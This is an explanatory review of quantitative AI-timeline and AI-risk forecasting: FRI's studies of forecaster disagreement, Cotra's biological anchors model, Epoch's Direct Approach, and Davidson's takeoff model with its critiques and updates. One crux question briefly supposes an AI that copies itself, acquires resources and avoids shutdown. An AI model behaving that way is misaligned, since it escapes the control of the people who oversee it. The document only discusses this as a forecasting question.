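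The same test casts doubt on the 0.4% estimate. Spread over 20 years, 0.4% is about a one in 5,000 chance each year that transformative AI arrives. A forecaster asked for the yearly chance that it does not arrive would have to answer 99.98% to match that estimate. An answer of 99% would imply an 18% chance of arrival by 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders came close to running this test in an appendix meant to show that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks. They listed 20 futures without transformative AI and two with it, which might suggest a neutral starting guess of 9%. They admitted that the reverse split would have suggested 91%. The split depends on how finely they described each side, so it supports neither number.

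The forum essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters take someone else's decomposition into stages and fill in their own probabilities. If the result is far from their usual estimate, either the stages or the estimate leaves something out.

### What would change forecasters' minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for questions whose answers would bring sceptical and concerned forecasters closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people on each side, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement.

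The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited an outside development, the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

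Participants also proposed cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned forecaster, the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

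Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's forecasts after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average to their present forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

A sceptic at 0.12% who gives a crux a 10% chance of a "yes" therefore cannot expect to go above 1.2% if the answer is "yes". Most of the convergence has to come from concerned forecasters lowering their estimates. If both people agree on how likely a "yes" is, and neither answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the expected gap in percentage points does not change. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

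In a hypothetical example, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and the chance of a dangerous test result at 50%. They would raise their risk estimate to 30% after a dangerous result and lower it to 10% after a clean one. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of a dangerous result at 10%, and would move to 0.6% after a dangerous result or about 0.04% after a clean one. The gap between their risk estimates is now 19.9 percentage points. A clean result would halve it, while a dangerous one would widen it to 29 points. The expected gap after the test is 11.9 points using the sceptic's probabilities for the result and 19.7 using the concerned forecaster's.

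The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, and they put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Differences like these affect every stage of a chain, so answering any single sub-question is unlikely to settle them.

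In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They asked each person which events would change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then which further events would matter if those occurred. The answers form a tree, with a new conditional probability at each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction risk.

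Each question's score is the expected change in a forecaster's belief from learning the answer, as a percentage of the expected change from learning whether extinction will happen. A question about a startling event scores low if the forecaster thinks the event will almost certainly not occur. The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3%. The second-best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would do large-scale administrative harm by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%.

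Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions were a weak comparison, since their writers had not designed them as evidence about extinction. The scores also come from only eight people, who often had to make difficult conditional forecasts very quickly. They measure how far a question would move each forecaster, rather than how far it would bring two sides together. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether alignment had succeeded. Forecasters who disagree about the risk may therefore need different evidence to change their minds. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts, so anyone can record in advance how far each answer would move them.

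## The biological anchors model and its compute requirement, 2020 to 2022

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, which modeled when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

For each future year, the model compares the compute needed to train transformative AI with the compute that the biggest spender could buy. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the probability that the required compute is no larger than the available compute. Cotra gave the requirement a wide probability distribution but projected the available compute along a single path.

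### From a brain to a training run

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised her steps in the discussion of the draft:

1. The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ floating point operations (FLOP) per second, though 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ are also plausible.
2. An AI built with 2020 methods would probably need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.
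3. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
4. A rule fitted to language models suggests training it on about 10¹³ pieces of data.
5. Each piece of data lasts for the effective horizon length, *H*, which is roughly how much the AI must process before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, the time a human would take to process the same material.

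Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10¹³ by *H* gives *H* × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's distributions centre on ten times that, which Shah attributed to her using whole distributions instead of medians. *H* could be one second for predicting the next word of a text, or a billion seconds (32 years) for learning to do research, so this input alone can change the requirement by a factor of a billion. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Cotra considered *H* the largest source of uncertainty.

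She split *H* into three ranges and added three other ways to estimate a compute requirement from biology. The model is named after these six "anchors".

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, *H* up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, *H* of years | 10³³ | 10% |
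| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | | 10% |

Each weight is the probability that the anchor describes the workable route that needs the least compute. The lifetime anchor got only 5% because it implied that transformative AI was already possible or nearly so, which seemed unlikely when neural networks had so few major commercial uses. The weights here follow Shah's summary. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, but the difference hardly matters, because moving 5% of the weight across five orders of magnitude shifts the average requirement by a quarter of an order of magnitude.

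### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

Cotra projected three trends affecting the compute that developers could afford. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The improvements in algorithms and price would also level off eventually.

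Without the ceilings, the model's core is a short formula. Let *R* be the required compute, *C* the effective compute that developers can afford today, and *g* the number of orders of magnitude that *C* gains each year. The wait *t* ends when

*C* × 10^(*gt*) = *R*, so *t* = log₁₀(*R*/*C*) / *g*

The wait until enough compute is available is the gap between required and available compute, in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders gained per year. If the gap is 10 orders and growth is 0.5 a year, the wait is 20 years, and an error of 3 orders in the requirement shifts the date by 6 years. If growth is 1 order a year, the wait is 10 years and the same error shifts the date by 3 years. An error in the disputed requirement therefore shifts the date less when growth is faster.

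From 2025 on, Cotra's three trends add up to about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so each additional order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays the forecast by about 2.6 years. Someone who believed only in the short horizon would expect transformative AI about 13 years earlier than someone who believed only in the long one.

With Cotra's own weights, the model gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She also gave ranges for other defensible inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) quotes her range of plausible medians as about 2040 to about 2090, although Shah's summary gives 2080 as the later limit. Cotra's best guess for the chance by 2036 was 18%, with a range of 2% to 45%. Shah dropped the genome anchor, made some other changes and got a median of about 2055. Another reader later recalled adjusting every parameter in Cotra's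 spreadsheet and getting about 2030.

### What the critics disputed

Yudkowsky rejected the method itself because he did not think the amount of computation an AI would need could be estimated from the amount the brain uses. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, arguing that if existing methods were not going to work until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

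Adding a second route can only make the forecast date earlier. Cotra had allowed for cheaper routes, but also for delays from regulation, missing data and unforeseen technical problems. She guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out at the median, but that the model's probabilities were too high for early dates and too low for late ones.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed that the model had most of the weaknesses people had pointed out. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set limits on AI's arrival date. That claim is weaker than a median of 2050 and less vulnerable to Yudkowsky's objection, since a new approach would only make AI arrive before the model's upper limit.

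The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected to particular inputs and thought the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of compute, would continue. The formula partly supports this view. Holding the price of compute constant after 2025 cuts growth from 0.39 to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year and delays reaching the medium-horizon anchor by eight years. Falling prices matter even more once spending reaches its ceiling, in the early 2040s on Cotra's assumptions, because they then account for about half of the remaining growth.

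He also noticed that Cotra, by her own account, had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years in her forecast, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a broad task that nobody can yet train an AI to do. She expected many readers to want a different figure.

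In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued more generally that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Almost all of the spread in its dates therefore came from the compute requirement. A variance-based sensitivity analysis of that version would have given these rates an index near zero, but only because Cotra had not let them vary.

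### The 2022 update

Two years after the draft, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. She gave a 35% chance by 2036, roughly double her earlier figure, and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason for Cotra's shorter timelines was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop the rest. That task needs a smaller network, and she thought it could do without the compute-intensive training that teaches an AI to learn new skills efficiently. Both changes favour short horizons. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the short one brings the date forward by about six years.

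She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models, with an effective horizon of about one second. The short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds, so this lowered the compute requirement by another 1.5 orders of magnitude and moved her forecast almost four years earlier. She had also overestimated the 2020 price of compute nearly tenfold, and correcting this moved the forecast two and a half years earlier. She also cited the continued success of larger models, surprisingly fast progress on some benchmarks, and the likelihood that profits and partly automated research would speed up the trends she had extrapolated.

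One new result, however, implied a later date. Cotra had assumed that training data needs grow more slowly than the number of parameters. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that the two should grow in proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, 600 times Cotra's figure, which would delay the date by about seven years.

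Cotra fixed the size of the network by comparing it with the brain. The more efficient training recipe calls for more data per parameter, so it raises the model's compute requirement and delays the forecast. Some readers found this backwards, since developers could always have kept using the old recipe. If the model had fixed the required performance instead, the same discovery would have moved the forecast earlier.

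### Epoch's Direct Approach

In February 2023 Epoch published the Direct Approach, a model that does specify a level of performance. It estimates how much compute a language model needs before a reader cannot distinguish its scientific writing from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) explains the method and tests its parameters.

The calculation starts from DeepMind's scaling law for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

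*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The excess, *L* − *E*, determines how fast an ideal judge gathers evidence that the text came from an AI. If the excess halves, the judge needs twice as much text to be equally sure. Human judges are slower, so Epoch multiplies the amount of text by a "human slowdown factor" ranging from 6.6 to 433. When a human would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains, Epoch counts the AI as good enough to automate science. Epoch regards the result as an upper bound, since an AI might transform science without imitating scientists.

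When compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, the excess falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). DeepMind's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, make that exponent about −0.15. Fooling a judge over ten times as much text then takes about 10^6.5, or three million, times as much compute, so the estimate of training compute is very sensitive to assumptions about human readers.

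Convergence Analysis changed the slowdown factor and the length of text in Epoch's online version. The middle column below applies the exponent to the midpoint of each range on a log scale.

| Change | Approximate extra compute | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 300 times | 2039 |
| Ten times as much text | 3 million times | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 100 million times | 2076 |

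Each extra order of magnitude delayed the median by about two and a half years in the first test and by more than five in the last, because Epoch's projected growth slows down. Reductions had less effect and never brought the median below 2025. Epoch had ruled out requirements that existing training runs, at up to 10²⁵ FLOP, would already have met.

In 2024, Epoch's researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's scaling law and concluded that the published values did not fit the data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into a separate version of the model that Epoch had released as code. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The two versions differ by two decades even with the original scaling law, probably because they use different ranges for the slowdown factor and the length of text.

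### The growth rates measured by 2026

It is too early to score a forecast of 2050, but the growth rates behind it can be checked. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares them with figures that John Crox compiled a year earlier from Epoch's data. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because developers trained for longer, which she had not modelled. Algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, whereas she had assumed about 1.3 times.

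Cotra's decision to slow the trend in image classifiers explains only about 30% of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress, measured on a log scale, because even the unadjusted trend implied only a 1.7-fold gain each year. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, since later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks and is slow where researchers have already made the easy gains. The 3.0-fold estimate is therefore less certain than a count of chips would be.

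The table shows the formula's result for each anchor at the two growth rates. Both columns start from the effective compute that Cotra's inputs imply for 2025, about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, and leave out the ceilings.

| Anchor | Years after 2025 at Cotra's later rate (2.5-fold a year) | Years after 2025 at the measured rate (10.7-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Short horizon | 12 | 5 |
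| Genome | 15 | 6 |
| Medium horizon | 19 | 7 |
| Long horizon | 25 | 10 |
| Evolution | 35 | 13 |

The anchors with the lowest and highest compute requirements are reached 33 years apart at Cotra's growth rate, but less than 13 years apart at the measured rate. For the medium-horizon anchor, correcting the growth rate moves the date more than 11 years earlier, as much as lowering the compute requirement by 4.5 orders of magnitude would.

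Alexander argues that the anchors, which attracted much of the criticism, made little difference to the model's estimates, because the higher and lower anchors balance out and keeping only the medium-horizon one gives almost the same result. This holds for the median under Cotra's weights, but putting all the weight on the highest or lowest anchors would still have moved the date by many years at the growth rate she assumed.

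He blames the error mainly on algorithmic progress. That fits the years up to 2025, because Cotra's estimates of spending and prices were close for that period, but after 2025 her inputs slow the growth of physical compute to about 1.9-fold a year. Correcting only her assumption about algorithmic progress cuts the medium-horizon wait from 19 years to 10, and correcting only the growth of physical compute cuts it to 11.

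Crox also put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which adds feedback from automated research, and got 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that compute-based models now generally centre on the 2030s. It recommends that independent groups test the models' assumptions and compare their predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates.

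These earlier dates assume that fast growth in compute lasts until developers reach the requirement. Part of that growth comes from rising spending, which cannot outpace the economy indefinitely. If growth fell back to 0.39 orders of magnitude a year with four orders still to go, those four would take about ten years instead of four, and the disagreement over the anchors would again shift the forecast by decades.

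## Davidson's takeoff model and its successors, 2023 to 2025

Cotra assumed that hardware prices would fall and algorithms would improve at a pace that did not depend on AI's capabilities. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy modeled partly capable AI systems as speeding up both trends. His Full Takeoff Model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive work, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gave with the same distribution for the compute requirement. The median takeoff lasted about three years.

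Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of his full text, he weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using the AI and could rearrange their work around it within a year. There must also be enough hardware to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson says the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but he chose it because a lower figure might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

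### The loop from compute to automation and back

The model moves forward in small steps of time and repeats the same calculation at each one:

1. It multiplies the efficiency of AI software, the compute that a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The result is the effective compute of that run.
2. It converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
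3. AI takes over those tasks and people move to the remaining ones, which raises the output of the economy and of hardware and software research.
4. The extra research improves chips and algorithms, and a richer economy spends more on training. Effective compute is therefore higher at the next step.

Investment also accelerates when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up". Inputs to hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and human labour in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%.

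The third step uses a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three of them, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All have a form that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Without machinery, the form is

*Y* = [average over all tasks of (labour on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ controls how well plentiful labour on one task makes up for scarce labour on another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5. When ρ is negative, the tasks that AI cannot do limit total output, however much work AI does on the others.

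Suppose AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks. The same number of people now work on the remaining 1 − *x*, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as much human labour. If AI only matches that amount on its own tasks, output rises by the same factor. If AI supplies unlimited labour, its tasks drop out of the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. Output then rises by

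(1 − *x*)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − *x*) = 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5 the last exponent is 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. The table gives the upper limit for three values of ρ.

| ρ | 20% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 3.1 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| −0.5 | 2.0 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| −1.25 | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | 63 times |

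The choice of ρ matters little early in takeoff but enormously near the end. Davidson's full model limits the largest gains by assigning some tasks to machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional machinery would raise GDP about sixfold and the rate of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the hardware that researchers use for experiments serves as the machinery.

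Two more parameters describe the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles compute per dollar about five times. Each doubling of cumulative software research doubles software efficiency only about 1.25 times, a number that later researchers have tried to estimate more precisely. For this figure, Davidson kept Cotra's cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

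### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that he interpolates the compute requirements for shares of tasks between 20% and 100%.

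His evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. In humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add about 120. If a network ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

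In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of the report considered much of this evidence the wrong kind. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest valuable task is for AI than the easiest one. AI can pass the whole human range in Go while remaining useless at many other jobs, so progress within one domain is weak evidence about the distance between domains. The reviewer also objected to averaging estimates that are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four, not the average of three.

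The gap matters because the length of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson estimated that, without any help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders would take eight years to cross. Growth is fastest at the start, when companies can still raise the share of the world's AI chips they devote to one training run. A gap of two orders would therefore take only two to three years, less than half as long.

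A more careful calculation of investment, still without automation, gives 12 years for the four orders of magnitude. Automation shortens this to about five years, and Davidson explains the size of this effect with a toy calculation. Let *u* be the share of tasks still to automate, which starts at 0.8. If *u* falls at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time, takeoff lasts 0.8 units. If research instead speeds up in proportion to 1/*u*, as people concentrate on the remaining tasks, takeoff lasts 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. The first takeoff is 2.5 times as long as the second, about the same ratio as in the full simulation.

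### What the Monte Carlo runs and the ranking found

Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples, a second one with a more aggressive distribution for the compute requirement, and a parameter-importance analysis.

For most inputs, half the draws fall between a conservative value and Davidson's best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value, spread evenly on a log scale. The compute requirement uses Cotra's distribution with small changes. Some inputs are correlated. For example, a high compute requirement tends to come with a wide gap, and fast growth in software spending with fast growth in hardware spending.

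| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, main run | 2030 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Full automation, aggressive run | 2027 | 2034 | 2055 |
| Takeoff, main run | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Takeoff, aggressive run | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |

The aggressive run lowers the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP. This brings the median date forward by almost ten years, or about two years per order of magnitude, and shortens the median takeoff by two-fifths. The takeoff figures exclude draws that do not reach full automation by 2100, which make up at least a tenth of the main run. The excluded draws are probably the slow ones, so the reported durations are too short as a summary of all the draws.

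The main run's median takeoff is also shorter than the five years that Davidson's best-guess inputs give. About a year of the difference comes from redrawing any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. The program kept the compute requirement fixed when it redrew the other inputs, and the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Most of the remaining difference comes from draws in which AI research is easier to automate than other work.

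Davidson then used his judgment to adjust the distribution for things the model omits. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because capabilities might jump suddenly. He otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in using AI and moving workers. His median stayed at three years, but his 90th percentile rose to 20 years.

The parameter-importance analysis changed one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. Davidson ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff:

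1. The compute required for full automation.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallelisation penalty, which reduces the gain from doing more research at the same time.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How severely the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research.
7. How far developers can replace training compute by letting an AI think for longer.

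This order applies to takeoff, and an input can matter more for the date of full automation. Letting AI think for longer ranks last, but including it brings full automation forward by about five years. Of the changes Davidson reports, changing the compute requirement affects the date most. Full automation comes in 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, in 2044 with his best guesses of 10³⁶ FLOP and four orders, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ FLOP and six orders.

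Epoch AI itself calls the parameter-importance analysis "superficial". The analysis changed one input at a time, so the reviewer also asked for each input's effect averaged over the other inputs' values, the interactions between pairs of inputs, and correlations across the Monte Carlo runs. These additions matter because the model's two top-ranked inputs, the gap and the training requirement for full automation, depend on each other. The gap cannot be wider than the distance between today's training runs and that requirement.

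### Why a narrower gap can delay full automation

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, narrowing the gap speeds up takeoff but delays full automation. With a narrow gap, AI becomes useful only when it is almost able to do everything, so researchers get little help from it before that point.

As an invented example, suppose developers have 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute and need 10³⁶ for full automation. Effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by 1.25 a year after that. If the gap between the 20% mark and full automation is four orders of magnitude, the mark is at 10³² FLOP. Developers take eight years to reach it and another 3.2 to reach full automation, for a total of 11.2. If the gap is two orders, they take 12 years to reach the mark and another 1.6 to reach full automation, for a total of 13.6. The smaller gap halves takeoff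 time but delays full automation by 2.4 years.

Setting every input to its "aggressive" value for takeoff therefore does not produce the earliest possible date. Whether a narrower gap delays the date or brings it forward also depends on which requirement stays fixed. If the requirement for 20% automation stays at 10³² FLOP and the requirement for full automation falls to 10³⁴, the same calculation gives 9.6 years, which is an earlier date.

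### The critic who edited the code

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found that if the hardest tasks are assumed to be 1,000 times harder to automate than Davidson thought, but the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same, the model predicts that AI will reach the 6% wake-up mark about two and a half years earlier. This is strange because the change reflects no new information about easy tasks.

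The cause was a few lines of code that set the requirement for each share of tasks. The code takes the seventh root of the gap as its unit. It divides the full requirement by the unit to the power of 7 to get the requirement for 20% of tasks, and by the unit to the power of 9.5 to get the requirement for 5%. Widening the gap above 20% therefore also widens the distances below 20%. The critic rewrote the code to keep the lower distances fixed. The table gives the requirements in powers of ten.

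| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder, original code | Same change, edited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

Making the hardest tasks harder cuts the requirement for the first 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12 in the original code, but has no effect on it in the edited version. Takeoff lasts 8.6 years with the original code and 11 with the edited code, a difference caused by an assumption that is not among the adjustable inputs.

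The critic also tried the opposite case, in which an algorithmic trick takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them with hardly any more compute. The original code raises the compute requirement for the easiest tasks to that of the hardest, which delays wake-up by three years and brings full automation forward by only just over a year. With the edited code, wake-up does not change and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier.

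Davidson replied to the critique that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. The critic conceded that the edited code ignores this possibility. Neither version is based on data. In his report, Davidson expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but his code makes the whole distance below 20% half as large as the distance above it. Correcting for that in the edited version brings full automation forward by a little over two years.

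The edit does not remove the trade-off between fast takeoff and early automation. In both versions, widening the gap with the final requirement fixed lowers the requirement for automating the first 20% of tasks. The critic disputed the trade-off on other grounds, arguing that whatever slows takeoff in reality may change several inputs together. If businesses struggle to fit AI into their work, for example, the gap may be wider, unautomated tasks may be a tighter constraint, and extra thinking time may be too expensive to use. Setting the gap to seven orders of magnitude and ρ to −1.25, and removing the option of longer thinking, gives a slower takeoff and a later date.

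The critic's broader complaint was that Davidson discussed how omissions might bias his results without first giving reasons to think the model's structure matched the world. The reviewer raised a specific structural doubt of this kind. Davidson multiplies hardware by software efficiency, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. But in one comparison of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, with the older LSTM networks, the transformers' advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed compute proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 1.18. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would then increase the advantage by

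(10³⁶ / 10²⁴)^0.18 ≈ 150

Three breakthroughs of this kind would add a factor of several million. The exponent comes from a single change of architecture, and the reviewer assumed it would hold over twelve orders of magnitude. If it does, Davidson's dates are too late, and varying the effective FLOP gap would not reveal the error.

### Arguments for longer timelines

Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop between automation and research but thought it would run more slowly. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* gives five independent reasons. Training data might get worse as AI-written text fills the internet or courts restrict the use of copyrighted work. More compute alone might not give 2020-era models reliable abstract reasoning. Automation might raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research. Parallel research might be less productive. A war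 over Taiwan might cut off the supply of advanced chips.

Kannegieter's clearest sensitivity test concerned parallel research. The model raises research output to a power, 0.7 by default, before adding it to the total. With the other inputs at the online version's best-guess settings, lowering the power to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. That is an extreme change in the power, because ten times as much research work gives about five times the progress at 0.7 but only 26% more at 0.1.

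A commenter repeated the test and found a delay of two years with the aggressive settings and three years with the commenter's own settings. Kannegieter agreed that "five years" applied only to the best-guess inputs. The commenter also questioned what the penalty for parallel effort represents. If an AI tool doubles every researcher's speed, it adds no people who might duplicate one another's work, so the penalty may not apply.

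Kannegieter estimated that an invasion of Taiwan would set progress back by 20 months, until another manufacturer caught up. Kannegieter quotes a 40% chance of invasion by 2035 from Metaculus, which makes the expected delay eight months. That is small compared with the effect of changing the compute requirement by a few orders of magnitude.

The arguments about data and reasoning are harder to translate into the model, which has no term for data and assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. Davidson lists both as limitations. He thinks leaving out data could bias the model's takeoff estimates in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce more of it. In his reply to Kannegieter, he pointed out that investors can spend a larger share of GDP on AI even if GDP does not grow, and that new talent entering the field offsets some of the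 diminishing returns. Kannegieter accepted both points.

### New data and GATE

The reviewer had suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its results for the next ten years with what happened. Later measurements provided another test and showed that the model's inputs were far off. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. The update also lowers the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that AI could probably already automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. Full automation comes around 2030 with both changes, and in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario.

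The effects of the two changes overlap. Faster growth makes the date less sensitive to the requirement, as in Cotra's model, so lowering the requirement now moves the date much less than it would have in 2023.

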